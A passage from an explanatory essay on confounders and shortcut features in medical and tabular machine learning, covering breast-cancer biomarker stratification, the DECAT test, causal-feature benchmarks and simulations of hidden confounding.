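| CDH1 mutation | Histological type | Lobular cancers | 0.79–0.89 | 0.49–0.54 | 0.25–0.40 |
| TP53 mutation | Oestrogen receptor | Receptor absent | 0.79–0.83 | 0.64–0.69 | 0.12–0.18 |
| Progesterone receptor | Oestrogen receptor | Receptor absent | 0.68–0.73 | 0.55–0.60 | 0.10–0.15 |

CDH1 is the most striking case. Lobular cancers, whose cells tend to grow in single file, often have a CDH1 mutation, and histological type accounts for 53% of the variation in mutation status in this sample. A classifier that recognises the growth pattern will therefore do well overall. Among lobular cancers, that pattern no longer helps, and the AUCs of about 0.5 are what we would expect if the classifier had learned little else. The TP53 classifiers kept more of their performance, so they probably used some other information about the mutation or its effects on the tissue.

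TITAN had the highest overall AUC of the foundation models for predicting CDH1 mutations, at 0.89, but the lowest among lobular cancers, at 0.49. Choosing a model by its overall AUC would not have helped doctors identify which lobular cancers had the mutation.

These figures overstate the typical loss somewhat, because Steiner and colleagues report the subgroup with the largest drop for each biomarker. Small groups also give unstable estimates. The researchers tried the same analysis for the oestrogen receptor, with CDH1 mutation as the potential confounder, but the relevant subgroup had only about five patients without the receptor. They could calculate an AUC in just 8 of 50 random splits of the data and do not treat the result as reliable.

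A drop in accuracy within a subgroup is also different from a measured failure at a new clinic. The model loses accuracy when the mix of cancers changes, or when doctors use it to make decisions within one type of cancer.

### Detecting the loss without knowing the confounder

Stratification requires a researcher to think of the confounder and have a record of it. Steiner and colleagues developed a tool called DECAT that is designed to work without either. For a single image model, it trains classifiers on two separate groups of patients and applies them to a third group with a different composition. It reports a spurious signal if the third group differs significantly along the direction that the classifier uses for its predictions and the two classifiers still rank the patients in that group similarly. If only the first condition holds, the result is inconclusive.

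In the breast cancer data, DECAT flagged a spurious signal for TP53 in up to 68% of random divisions of the patients, and for CDH1 in up to 56%. These are the highest rates among the five foundation models, at the composition where DECAT flagged the most. TITAN's predictions of CDH1 had the largest drop, but DECAT flagged a spurious signal for them in only 8% of divisions and was inconclusive in the other 92%.

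The drops in AUC are better evidence of confounding here than DECAT's results. Steiner and colleagues changed the makeup of the third group by selecting patients by their predicted scores, which makes a significant difference likely whatever the scores are based on. The test result then depends mostly on whether the two classifiers agree, and they acknowledge that this partly reflects how strong the classifiers are. A model that used only legitimate signal might also fail the test.

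DECAT did better on a larger and more varied sample. Across 16 genes and many cancer types, it reported spurious signals more often for the predictions that lost more accuracy within a single cancer type. The rank correlation was between 0.81 and 0.94, depending on the foundation model.

### Cancer type and hospital together

That larger sample contained 8,979 patients with 32 types of cancer, which makes cancer type another potential confounder. Some types usually have many more mutations than others, so a classifier can predict whether a tumour has an unusually high number of mutations by recognising the organ it came from.

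For one model, Steiner and colleagues compared the AUC over all patients with the AUC among patients with the same type of cancer. The AUC within a cancer type was lower by 0.24 for predicting the number of mutations, 0.08 for the patient's age and 0.06 for TP53 mutation. Cancer type accounts for 44% of the variation in the number of mutations, 27% in age and 34% in TP53 mutation. The strength of the association with cancer type does not alone determine the loss, since TP53 mutation is more closely related to cancer type than age is, but its AUC fell slightly less.

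The researchers also compared patients whose samples came from the same institution. For the number of mutations, the AUCs of the five foundation models fell from between 0.84 and 0.88 to between 0.60 and 0.69. Each site code in the atlas covers only one type of cancer, so comparing patients from the same site removes differences between cancer types as well as differences between hospitals, such as staining and scanning. The fall is well measured, but the loss of either or both could explain it.

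A further test suggests that institutions contribute to the lost accuracy, though it does not measure how much. Among patients with the same type of cancer, those with the highest predicted scores came from certain institutions more often than the distribution of the outcome could explain. All five foundation models showed this pattern for age and number of mutations, and four showed it for TP53.

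### Where the confounders came from and which tests exposed them

The table lists the main cases. The figures measure different things, so a larger fall in one row does not mean that its model was more confounded.

| Task | Confounder | Why it was associated with the outcome | Test that exposed it | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Hospital | Different patients and labelling standards | New hospital | 0.93 | 0.82 |
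| Hip fracture | Patient traits, scanner and other hospital processes | Probably doctors' suspicions and patients' routes through the hospital | Matching | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| CDH1 mutation | Histological type | Tumour biology | Stratification | 0.79–0.89 | 0.49–0.54 |
| Number of mutations | Cancer type and institution | Tumour biology and the way the atlas collected samples | Stratification | 0.84–0.88 | 0.60–0.69 |

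Image acquisition can make a confounder visible to a model, but something else must link the confounder to the outcome. A metal token on an X-ray would be harmless if every hospital had the same rate of pneumonia. In other cases, the visible object is there because someone already suspects the disease. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that was more likely to classify a skin lesion as cancerous if the photograph contained a ruler, because rulers appeared more often beside cancerous lesions. It also mentions a model whose melanoma scores rose when surgeons had drawn on the skin.

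An external test set is most useful when the association is specific to a particular place. In Indiana, the pneumonia network could not use the hospital to predict pneumonia, because it had not been trained on Indiana's X-rays and all the test patients came from the same source. But a new hospital usually differs from the old one in several ways. The Indiana patients were less ill and their labels were stricter, so the test could show a lower AUC but not which difference caused it.

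Such a test can also miss a confounder that exists everywhere. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. Many X-rays with this diagnosis show the tube, so a network may learn to detect the tube and pass tests at many hospitals. It would then fail in an emergency department, where patients have not yet been treated. Lobular breast cancers pose a similar problem, since there is no reason to expect the relation between growth pattern and CDH1 mutations to disappear in another country.

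Matching and stratification can expose these widespread confounders because they compare patients for whom the confounder is the same. Researchers can use either method with data from a single hospital, provided the right variable is recorded. Matching on age and gender revealed no problem with the hip fracture model, and researchers could not have stratified Mount Sinai's X-rays by colour inversion until they noticed that some images were inverted.

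Detecting recruitment bias requires comparing the participants with the general population. In the smartphone study of Parkinson's disease described earlier, balancing the volunteers by age and gender could show how much the classifiers depended on those variables. But to learn that women were over-represented among the participants with the disease, one also has to know what share of all people with Parkinson's are women.

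Labelling habits may be the hardest to detect, because they affect the labels used to score the model. If the Indiana labels had come from the same software as Mount Sinai's, a network would have scored higher on the external test by predicting that software's mistakes. Finding those mistakes would require someone to relabel a sample of the X-rays by a common standard.

Until recently, few developers would have found any of these faults. Kelly and colleagues cite a review of 516 studies of AI for medical imaging, only 6% of which tested their models on external data.

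## How is a confounder told apart from legitimate signal?

The variables behind the losses in hospital data ranged from scanner model to tumour growth pattern, and some of them are really connected to the diagnosis. Studying the training sample more closely will not always show which ones a model should ignore, because different causes can produce the same data.

### Two causal explanations for the same data

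In an invented survey, X records whether a person exercises regularly, c whether they are overweight, and y whether they have high blood pressure. Half of the people are overweight. Of these, 20% exercise, compared with 80% of the others. High blood pressure affects 60% of overweight people and 20% of the rest, whether or not they exercise.

Weight could be a common cause here, if being overweight makes exercise harder and also raises blood pressure (exercise ← weight → blood pressure). It could also be a mediator, if exercise keeps weight down and thereby lowers blood pressure (exercise → weight → blood pressure). The two graphs correspond to two ways of writing the joint distribution:

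Common cause: P(X, c, y) = P(c) × P(X | c) × P(y | c)

Mediator: P(X, c, y) = P(X) × P(c | X) × P(y | c)

These are equal because P(c) × P(X | c) and P(X) × P(c | X) are both the joint probability of X and c. The two explanations therefore fit the survey equally well, however large it is.

Under either explanation, 28% of the people who exercise have high blood pressure, compared with 52% of those who don't. A model that predicts blood pressure from exercise is at first equally accurate in both cases. Suppose a campaign then persuades everyone to exercise, so the model predicts a 28% risk for everyone. This prediction is right if weight is a mediator, because the people who start exercising lose weight. If weight is a common cause, nobody's weight changes, 40% of people still have high blood pressure, and the model's predictions are 12 percentage points too low on average.

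Komeyer, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024), in *Correct deconfounding enables causal machine learning for precision medicine and beyond*, make the same point with real data from the UK Biobank, where they predicted hand grip strength from the brain's grey matter volume. The correlation between total grey matter volume and grip strength was 0.44 overall, but 0.22 among men and 0.15 among women. A model using the volumes of separate brain regions had an R² of 0.40. This fell to 0.03 when the researchers regressed out sex by subtracting from each measurement the part that a linear formula can predict from sex.

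They take the weaker correlations within each sex as a sign that sex is a confounder, and say that a mediator would not have produced this pattern. But in the exercise example, the association between exercise and blood pressure disappears within each weight group whether weight is a confounder or a mediator. Their conclusion is still reasonable, but the support for it comes from biology rather than from the correlations. Brain volume does not determine a person's sex, so sex cannot be on a causal path from brain volume to grip strength.

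### Paths that hold in new settings

Knowing the causal graph is still not enough, because predictions based on either kind of variable can succeed or fail. *A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction* (Bellamy, Hernán and Beam, 2022) classifies features by whether their association with the outcome will last. The classification uses open paths, which are routes through a causal graph along which two variables can become associated. A path is open if none of its forks or mediators has been conditioned on, and if each of its colliders, or an effect of that collider, has been conditioned on.

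Their example is a model that diagnoses COVID-19 from chest X-rays. It learns from four hospitals' images, and its developers want to use it in other hospitals as well. Bellamy and colleagues distinguish three types of feature:

- **Non-shortcut features** are connected with the outcome only through open paths that are conserved between training and deployment. Lung opacity is an example, because COVID-19 should affect the lungs whichever hospital takes the X-ray.
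- **Shortcut features** are connected with the outcome through at least one open path that is not conserved. Some hospitals treat more COVID-19 patients than others, so a hospital's watermark on the X-ray helps to predict the disease. This stops working at a hospital with a different watermark or none.
- **Irrelevant features**, such as the number of ribs, have no open path to the outcome in the training data. They may correlate with it by chance, but a model will discard them if it has enough data.

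In this example, COVID-19 affects which hospital admits a patient, and the hospital determines the watermark, so the hospital is a mediator between the disease and the image. The watermark is still a shortcut. Bellamy and colleagues also draw graphs in which a shortcut shares a common cause with the outcome, or affects the outcome directly, but only in the training setting. For prediction, it matters less whether c is a common cause or a mediator than whether the path through c will still exist where doctors use the model.

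Whether a feature is a shortcut can depend on the model's intended use. The watermark would remain informative within the four original hospitals if patients kept reaching them in the same way.

Bellamy and colleagues acknowledge that their classification is qualitative, because they do not define a "conserved path" quantitatively. This is a serious gap because the classification depends on how much an association can change before its path no longer counts as conserved. Severe infections presumably affect the lungs more than mild ones, and some hospitals see more severe cases than others, so the association between infection and lung opacity would vary between hospitals. If any change in strength meant that a path was not conserved, even lung opacity would be a shortcut. If the association had to disappear completely, a model could lose most of its accuracy through a path still classified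 as conserved.

The definition of harm used here suggests that a path is conserved well enough if using it does no harm in the population of interest. In the earlier worked example, the threshold was 80% agreement with the outcome, which was the accuracy of the real signal. The threshold therefore can't be a property of the path alone.

Bellamy and colleagues also argue that causal knowledge is the only way to distinguish shortcuts from other predictive features. This is right for a single sample, but data from a fifth hospital could also show that the watermark is a shortcut. Causal knowledge has the advantage of applying to hospitals that nobody has tested. For example, anyone who knows why the watermark predicts COVID-19 can foresee that it will fail at a hospital that doesn't use one.

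### Statistical association and biological relevance

Researchers rarely have a complete causal graph for dozens of variables. Komeyer, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024) offer a simpler approach in *Confounder control in biomedicine necessitates conceptual considerations beyond statistical evaluations*, also using grip strength as their example. They place each candidate confounder on two axes, its statistical association with the data and its biological relevance to the task.

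The statistical axis shows how strongly 130 variables in the UK Biobank correlated with grip strength and grey matter volume. Almost all correlated with grip strength to some degree, so treating every associated variable as a confounder would include nearly all of them. The biological axis shows how closely two variables are related biologically, from a negligible link to expressing almost the same biology. Sex is near the top because it affects testosterone, which affects muscle mass and therefore grip strength. The scan site is at the bottom.

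A variable's positions on the two axes can differ. The length of a person's working week correlated more strongly with grip strength (0.25) than age did (0.16, ignoring the sign). Komeyer and colleagues would still consider adjusting for age and not for the working week, because they want to know how the brain itself relates to strength, and age affects both the brain and strength.

They also measured how much these choices matter. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual grip strength in people whose data the models had not seen.

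| Model | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Grey matter volume, linear model, no adjustment | 0.64 |
| Functional connectivity (how activity in different brain regions varies together) instead of grey matter volume | 0.58 |
| Nonlinear algorithm instead of a linear one | 0.58 |
| Sex and age regressed out of grey matter volume | 0.08 |

Adjusting for two variables reduced the correlation by 0.56, while changing the features or the algorithm reduced it by 0.06. The comparison is imperfect because the connectivity model was trained on data from 3,337 people and the basic one on data from 22,276, and because it includes only one alternative set of features and one alternative algorithm. But the difference between 0.56 and 0.06 is too large for these limitations to explain.

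The experiment does not show that the adjusted model is better. The unadjusted model should keep most of its advantage in almost any new population, because men will still be stronger than women on average. But its accuracy is not evidence of a connection between the brain and grip strength beyond what sex and age explain.

Komeyer and colleagues admit that the order of variables in the middle of the biological axis can be subjective. They consider this a minor problem because the aim is to make researchers explain their choices. A bigger difficulty is that researchers can't tell from biological relevance alone whether to adjust for a variable. In the Alzheimer's sample described earlier, scanner field strength was strongly associated with the diagnosis but had no biological link to it. It therefore falls in the same part of the grid as the working week, which Komeyer and colleagues see no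 biological reason to adjust for. Yet field strength is one of the clearest confounders in the literature. The grid is useful for listing candidate confounders, but deciding whether to adjust for one also requires knowing how the association arose and what the model is for.

### Four questions to ask about a variable

These approaches, together with the definition of harm used here, suggest four questions to ask about a candidate confounder c:

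1. Does the relation between c and the outcome hold in the population of interest?
2. Does the model add information about the outcome beyond c itself?
3. Would the user accept c as a reason for the prediction?
4. Would the outcome change if c changed?

One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the association will hold in the population of interest. In *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* (2022), Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues give the example of head movement. People with many diseases move more in a scanner than healthy people do, and movement affects the images. Chyzhyk and colleagues argue that making a model ignore movement is counterproductive if future patients will also move more. But they recommend removing the scanner's effect when two sites have different scanners and one happened to recruit more patients, because that association is incidental.

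**Information beyond c.** A model can pass the first test and still predict no better than the confounder alone. Chyzhyk and colleagues predicted fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, from brain scans of about 600 adults aged 18 to 88. On a test with scores from 11 to 44, the predictions were off by 4.10 points on average, compared with 4.03 for predictions from age alone. The researchers then tested the scan model on people chosen so that age and intelligence were almost unrelated. Its average error was 4.31, compared with 4.60 for models trained on shuffled scores, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). The scans therefore added little or no information beyond age.

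Similar accuracy alone would not have established this, because two equally accurate predictors can make different mistakes. A more direct test is to check whether a model given both c and the scan-based prediction does better than a model given only c.

**The reasons a user would accept** depend on what the user already knows and what decision they have to make. A doctor who can read a patient's age from the records may not want a scan model to report it again as a finding. A rejected job applicant may object to a model that used their sex, even if using it made the model more accurate.

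**Changing c.** *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) describes a popular test of causation, in which a correlation between two variables is causal if changing one also changes the other. Its example is tides and the brightness of the night, which both depend on the phase of the moon. Lighting up the sky would not change the tides, but brightness could still help to predict them. Lung opacity would also fail the test, because it is an effect of COVID-19, not a cause. A "no" to the fourth question is therefore not a reason to reject a variable. The question matters most when someone plans to act on c, such as by treating it.

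### Verdicts on five variables

The table applies the questions to five cases. Some of the answers are judgements, because nobody has measured the relevant quantity.

| Outcome and variable c | Does the relation hold in the population of interest? | Does the model add information beyond c? | Would the user accept c as a reason? | Would changing c change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease; field strength | Only if scanners and patients are matched as in the sample | Not if it relies on field strength alone | No | No |
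| Alzheimer's disease; age | Yes among older people in general, no among patients of the same age | Unknown without a comparison with age alone | For a general risk estimate, but not as a finding from the scan | Risk rises with age, but nobody can change a person's age |
| Chronic alcohol use; sex | Plausibly, but not measured | Probably little | Probably not | Hard to define |
| Sex; total brain volume | Yes among adults, no among people with equal brain volumes | Unknown without a comparison with volume alone | Depends on the purpose | No |
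| Mutation; tumour grade | Probably across all tumours, but not within one grade | Some, in the study described earlier | For deciding which tumours to test, but not for replacing the test | Probably not |

**Field strength** is a confounder for almost any realistic use, because a hospital has no reason to reproduce the imbalance in the training sample. If a hospital sent patients with suspected Alzheimer's to one particular machine, the association might hold, but the model's predictions would only reflect what the doctors already suspected.

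**Age** is legitimate signal for estimating an older person's risk of Alzheimer's disease, but a confounder for comparing patients of the same age. People of the same age differ in how old their brains look, so a model that treats every sign of ageing as a sign of Alzheimer's can still rank these patients wrongly. Some of that variation may come from early disease, so age and signal are hard to separate. Chyzhyk and colleagues consider it important to ask whether brain imaging gives an accurate diagnosis beyond the effect of age.

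**Sex** is only a potential confounder in the model of alcohol use, because Rane and colleagues did not measure whether using sex did harm. The gap between men's and women's drinking can differ between countries and generations, so a model trained on one sample may exaggerate the gap in another. In a study of how alcohol relates to the brain, sex should count as a confounder in the broader sense, because we learn little about alcohol from a model that mostly detects men. The network performed weakly, so it is doubtful that an MRI scan adds much to knowing a person's sex.

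Of eight variables, Rane and colleagues found only total brain volume encoded in the last layer of their network for predicting sex. Men have larger brains on average, so volume is legitimate signal if the purpose is to catch scans filed under the wrong patient. If researchers want to learn whether male and female brains are organised differently, they need to control for volume because it is an obvious alternative explanation for the network's predictions. Sex affects volume in both cases, so controlling for volume removes a real effect of sex, which is appropriate only if the researchers are interested in the other effects.

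Tumour grade is legitimate signal for choosing which tumours to send for genetic testing, as long as its relation to the mutation holds among the hospital's patients. It is a confounder for a model meant to replace the genetic test, because doctors would need that model to tell which tumours of the same grade have the mutation. The causal role of grade may differ between mutations. If a mutation makes cells grow abnormally, grade mediates between the mutation and the image, and removing it would discard some of the mutation's visible effects. If grade and the mutation both result from some other process in the tumour, grade is only an indirect clue to the mutation.

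A stable biological association can also mislead a model in other cancers. According to *Applications of artificial intelligence in the analysis of histopathology images of gliomas* (2024), nearly all gliomas (a type of brain tumour) that lack two stretches of chromosome also have a mutation in an IDH gene, but the reverse is not true. As with MSI and BRAF mutations, a model that recognised only the missing stretches would miss the IDH mutation in every other tumour that has it.

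Biological knowledge can also show that a model has learned a false association. The models in *Determining breast cancer biomarker status and associated morphological features using deep learning* mostly seemed to use known relations between the appearance of tissue and its biomarkers. But they usually classified tissue from mucinous (mucus-producing) tumours as lacking hormone receptors, although most of these tumours have them. The paper suggests that the models may have had too few examples.

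The decision is easier for technical variables. The review *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer* describes a study by Bustos and colleagues that treated two such variables as sources of bias: the project a tissue sample came from and the glass slide it was on. Neither is part of the tumour, so removing their effects can lose biological information only if the project or slide happens to be associated with that information in the data.

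### When the answers conflict

A relation can hold in the population of interest and still be an unacceptable reason for a prediction. Bell and Wang give the example of software that detects abusive comments online. Because abuse often targets minority groups, comments that mention these groups are more likely to be abusive, and this association is stable. But software that relies on it will wrongly flag harmless comments, such as those where people describe themselves as gay. Relying on the association may improve average accuracy while causing more errors for the people the software is supposed to protect.

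A legitimate signal can also fail to generalise. In the earlier food stamp example, anyone would accept a household's income as a reason for the prediction, and changing it can change whether the household qualifies. Yet a model trained in one US state can fail in another because the eligibility rules differ. Calling income a confounder would be misleading, since it is the signal the model was meant to use.

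For accuracy in use, the relation in the population of interest should take priority, because it determines whether a model loses anything by using c. A model that adds nothing beyond c may be accurate but not worth its cost. When a user rejects c as a reason, it is often because the stated population is too broad. For abusive comments, developers could also measure accuracy among comments that mention a minority group. Every comment in that set contains such a mention, so the model has to use something else to separate abusive comments from harmless ones. Similarly, a doctor who objects to a model's use of age probably needs the model to distinguish patients of similar ages.

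Restating the population does not resolve every conflict. A person may believe it is wrong to judge anyone's drinking by their sex, even if the resulting probabilities are correct for men and for women, and more data on accuracy would not answer that objection.

### Does "extraneous" conceal a value judgement?

If a variable's status depends on what users want, the word "extraneous" in Rane and colleagues' definition may seem to pass off a preference as a fact about the data. Bell and Wang's survey of 287 machine learning papers supports this objection. They found that researchers rarely used a causal definition of spurious correlations. Instead, they objected to correlations for four kinds of reason, and some papers gave more than one:

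| Reason for objecting to a correlation | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| It does not generalise to new data | 44% |
| It is not relevant to the task | 36% |
| It is socially or ethically harmful | 28% |
| A human would not use it | 18% |

Even generalisation involves choosing which distributions matter, because no model can do well on every possible one. Bell and Wang found that researchers rarely specify which distributions they have in mind. A "natural" change in a set of photographs could mean pictures from another city or another continent, and a correlation might hold in the other city but not on the other continent. Relevance also depends on a choice. One widely used image collection labels a photograph of an angler holding a tench, a freshwater fish, as "tench", and the angler is irrelevant only because of how the collection's creators defined the task.

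The best reply is that developers can state the population and purpose in advance. For example, they might specify that a model for predicting Alzheimer's disease is for memory-clinic patients aged 65 to 80, scanned on either type of scanner, and that it must distinguish those who will develop dementia within three years from others of the same age. They could also name the simpler predictor it must outperform. Whether the model's use of field strength or age does harm is then a factual question. People who disagree about the purpose can still agree on the answer for each purpose.

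Choosing the population before testing is important, because developers who see the results first can pick the one that suits their model. For example, the hip fracture model looked useful with randomly chosen controls but useless with closely matched ones, and its developers could have defended either comparison afterwards.

Choosing the population and purpose is still a value judgement, and developers may not be the best people to make it. Bell and Wang mention a proposal by David Lopez-Paz and colleagues that parties with different interests, including the intended users, should define the tests. No one can list every future use of a model, so a variable that was harmless for the original purpose needs to be reassessed when a hospital adopts the model for a different purpose.

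With the population fixed, whether a variable is extraneous matters less than the objection implies, because it doesn't affect how much accuracy a model loses by using the variable. It only affects what we call the problem, which is a confounder if the variable was outside the task, as with the scanner, and a change in the intended signal if it wasn't, as with income and food stamps.

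## Can a model do better by using the confounder?

In tabular data about people, models that also used variables other than the causes of the outcome were more accurate in new places and groups than models that used only the causes. This is the best evidence against restricting models to causes. The failures in hospitals suggest that restriction because a cause should have the same effect wherever the model is used, while other associations may change.

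### Sixteen prediction tasks

*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested the rule on 16 classification tasks, such as predicting whether a person has diabetes, has a high income or voted in a presidential election. Each dataset covers several domains, which are places or groups whose data may follow different distributions. The income models were trained on data from the rest of the United States and tested on a new domain, New England. The unemployment models were tested on people without a high school diploma.

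The researchers sorted the features using published research and expert advice. They called a feature causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the reverse is hard to argue. The larger "arguably causal" set also included features that plausibly affect the outcome, even if the outcome may also affect them. Anti-causal features are effects of the outcome. Only four of the 25 features in the diabetes data were causal: sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity and diet were only arguably causal, because people with diabetes often change how they eat. High blood pressure was anti-causal, because diabetes raises the risk of it.

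Nastl and Hardt trained many kinds of model on each set of features, tuned them only on data from the training domains, and measured their accuracy in the new domain. In all 16 tasks, the models with all the features had the highest accuracy in both the training and new domains, within the error bars. In seven tasks, the models with only causal features did little more than predict the most common answer for everyone.

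Reddy and colleagues later repeated the comparison on eight of the tasks, and their averages show the size of the differences. These are the results for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees:

| Features | Accuracy, training domains | Accuracy, new domain | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 81.2% | 69.9% | 11.3 |
| Arguably causal | 84.8% | 76.7% | 8.1 |
| All | 85.2% | 77.0% | 8.2 |

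Almost all the improvement came from adding the arguably causal features. The remaining features added only 0.3 points in the new domain, and three of the four other methods Reddy and colleagues tried did slightly better without them. The results are therefore strong evidence against using only features that are certain to be causal, but much weaker evidence that clearly non-causal features help.

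The anti-causal features are an exception. In the five tasks that had them, these features alone predicted no better than a constant answer in the training domains, and in two of those tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. Yet adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain in all five. The combination may have worked because a symptom can be hard to interpret without knowing who has it.

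Nastl and Hardt also checked whether they had misclassified features, partly by trying 500 random feature subsets for each task. Subsets significantly beat the full set in only one task, predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly at a new school. The better subsets all left out the skill that the question tested, even though that skill clearly affects whether the student answers correctly. Causal effects can also differ between places. They note that smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but had much less effect in California.

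The benchmark is limited as evidence about confounders because most of its non-causal features are ordinary facts about people, and its new domains were not selected for associations that disappear or reverse there. It also contains no images, in which a model can find traces of variables that nobody recorded.

### When a hidden cause shifts

The theory behind the rule assumes that the data include all the direct causes of the outcome. Reddy and colleagues argue that this is rarely true, and that the missing causes explain the benchmark results. Suppose that a hidden variable U affects both the input X and the outcome y. A state's economic policies, for example, may affect both household income and who receives food stamps. The relation between X and y is then

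P(y | X) = Σ P(y | X, u) × P(u | X)

where the sum runs over the values of U. The first factor may be the same everywhere. The second depends on how common each value of U is, so P(y | X) can change between domains even if every causal mechanism stays the same. This can happen even when X itself is a cause of y.

Reddy and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulated regression in which y increases with X within each domain, but the line fitted to the pooled data slopes downwards. The equations of a closely related simulation in the same paper show how this happens:

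X = 0.3U + noise

y = X − 2U + noise

To calculate the slopes, assume that both noise terms have a variance of 1, that U has a variance of 1 within each domain, and that its average is −2 in one training domain and 2 in the other. Raising X by 1 while U stays fixed raises y by 1. But cases with a high X also tend to have a high U, which lowers y. Within a domain, X has a variance of 1.09 and a covariance with U of 0.3, so the slope is

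1 − 2 × 0.3/1.09 = 0.45

Pooling the two domains increases the variance of U from 1 to 5. The variance of X becomes 1.45 and its covariance with U becomes 1.5, so the slope is

1 − 2 × 1.5/1.45 = −1.07

The pooled slope has the wrong sign as an estimate of the effect of X. It still gives the best linear forecast from X alone for a case from the same mix of domains, because a case with a high X is more likely to come from the domain with a high U. The forecast becomes unreliable when the mix changes. The table gives the calculated mean squared error of six prediction rules in two new domains.

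| Prediction rule | Error where U averages 0 | Error where U averages 4 |
|---|---|---|
| X alone, pooled slope of −1.07 | 7.2 | 37.6 |
| X alone, causal slope of 1 | 5.0 | 69.0 |
| X alone, slope of −5.67 | 45.4 | 45.4 |
| X and the domain's average X | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| X and a measurement of U (error variance 0.25) | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| X and U | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The causal slope gives the worst forecasts in the second domain because it ignores U, whose high values there lower y by 8 on average. Adding the domain's average X helps because it reveals the domain's average U, but this requires a batch of cases from the new domain. Using the measurement of U works even better, although the measurement itself has no effect on y. In their own simulation, Reddy and colleagues found that the error fell as they added up to 20 variables that each weakly reflected U.

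A label identifying the domain would not have worked as well as the domain's average X. Gnecco, Peters and colleagues (*Boosted Control Functions*, 2023) point out that knowing which hospital a case comes from does not improve predictions for hospitals absent from the training data. They also warn that a model with latitude and longitude as inputs can extrapolate badly to areas outside its training data.

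Gnecco and colleagues prove that a relation with the smallest possible worst-case error can exist despite hidden confounding, provided that the shifts take a particular form. In this example, it is the rule with a slope of −5.67. Its errors do not depend on U, so they are equally large in every domain. It beats the pooled slope only when the average of U is more than about 4.5 from zero, which makes it a poor choice for anyone who doesn't need to guard against extreme shifts. Mild shifts could also explain why the causal features did so badly in the benchmark. In Nastl and Hardt's own simulations, causal features gave the best accuracy in a new domain only when the shift was strong.

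It is less certain that hidden causes explain the benchmark. Reddy and colleagues estimated how much the domain reveals about the outcome once the features are known, and took the shifts they found as a sign of hidden confounding. But seven of their eight estimates are around 2 bits, and a yes-or-no outcome can contain at most 1 bit of information. Shifts can also have other causes, such as a change in how people record the data.

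Their general theorem also has a problem. They claim that, under hidden confounding, a model should learn as much as possible about the relation between X and y within each domain. The proof combines two inequalities, one requiring a quantity to be at most zero and the other requiring it to be at least zero. Both can hold only if the quantity is zero, which means that knowing the domain does not change how much the features reveal about the outcome. That is not true in general. However, the regression example doesn't depend on the theorem, and it is enough to show that a variable related to a hidden cause can improve predictions.

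### Giving the model the confounder as an input

If a potential confounder c has been recorded, developers can give it to the model directly. In the simulation by Rao and colleagues mentioned earlier, doing this with a biased sample was harmful only when the model had the wrong mathematical form.

Suppose, for example, that healthy brains have a volume of 1,200 ml in women and 1,300 ml in men, and that a clinical score rises by 3 points for every 10 ml of shrinkage. The biased training sample contains women whose brains have shrunk by 0 or 10 ml and men whose brains have shrunk by 20 or 30 ml. A linear model that uses only volume learns that scores rise with brain volume, although within each gender they fall. With gender as a second input, the model can subtract the normal size difference between men and women, so it recovers the true formula. Its predictions are correct for everyone, including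 men with low scores.

Suppose that the relation is curved, so that shrinkage of 0, 10, 20 and 30 ml gives scores of 0, 6, 8 and 9. The same linear model with both inputs has a mean squared error of 1.6 on the biased sample, but 2.7 in a population where men and women have the same scores. If it had been trained on a sample of that population, its error there would have been 1.7. A straight line cannot fit the curve exactly in either case, but training on the biased sample makes it fit best for the women with low scores and the men with high ones.

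Rao and colleagues also gave c to models that used real brain scans. They trained the models on biased samples and tested them on samples in which c was unrelated to the outcome. Adding gender as an input raised the mean squared error from 8.02 to 8.43 when predicting scores on a dementia test, and adding the scanning site raised it from 30.1 to 31.5 when predicting age. Both increases were modest, at about 5%.

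The researchers attribute this harm to the models' having the wrong form, but their sampling is another possible cause. They created the biased samples by favouring certain combinations of c and the outcome, which changes how c relates to the outcome among people with similar scans. Even a model with the right form would have learned that changed relation. The worked example with two signals has the same problem, since its model has exactly the right form but still fails when c stops being related to the illness. The invented brain example avoids this only because volume and gender together determine the score, so selection cannot change the score for a given volume and gender.

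### What has to stay the same

These results are compatible with the failures of confounded models. What matters is whether c has the same relation to the outcome, given the rest of the input x, in the training sample S and the population of interest T:

P_S(y | x, c) = P_T(y | x, c)

If this holds, a model with the right form and enough data of the relevant kinds will do at least as well with c as without it. The overall association between c and y can still change. In the regression example, U is more common in some domains than others, but y always equals X − 2U plus noise. Field strength doesn't meet the condition. Patients with identical brains have different chances of an Alzheimer's diagnosis on the two types of scanner, but only because of how the sample came about.

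The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the worked example, using c still improved accuracy after its relation to the outcome weakened slightly.

Nastl and Hardt suggest a related explanation for their results. If the domains contain the same kinds of cases in different proportions, the best classifier in one domain should be the best in all of them. This is true if the proportions depend only on the features. If they also depend on the outcome, as when a study recruits mostly old patients and young controls, the best classifier can change.

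Whether the condition holds can depend on how people use the predictions. Nastl and Hardt describe a model trained on data from hospital patients with pneumonia and intended to identify those who could safely stay at home. In the data, patients with asthma had a lower risk of death because hospitals sent them to intensive care. That relation would hold for future patients who received the same care, but not for those whom doctors sent home because of the model's prediction.

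To decide whether to use c, someone therefore needs to know several things about the population:

- **Why c predicts the outcome among otherwise similar cases.** A reason such as body size or a lasting effect of a disease is more likely to persist than a recruitment rule or a hospital policy.
- **Which combinations of c and the other inputs will occur.** If old patients without the disease were rare in training, predictions for them depend heavily on the model's form.
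- **Whether c will be available and mean the same thing.** A hospital code is of little use at a hospital with no code in the training data.
- **How large a shift the model has to withstand.** A rule that is best on average can be far from the best in an extreme case.

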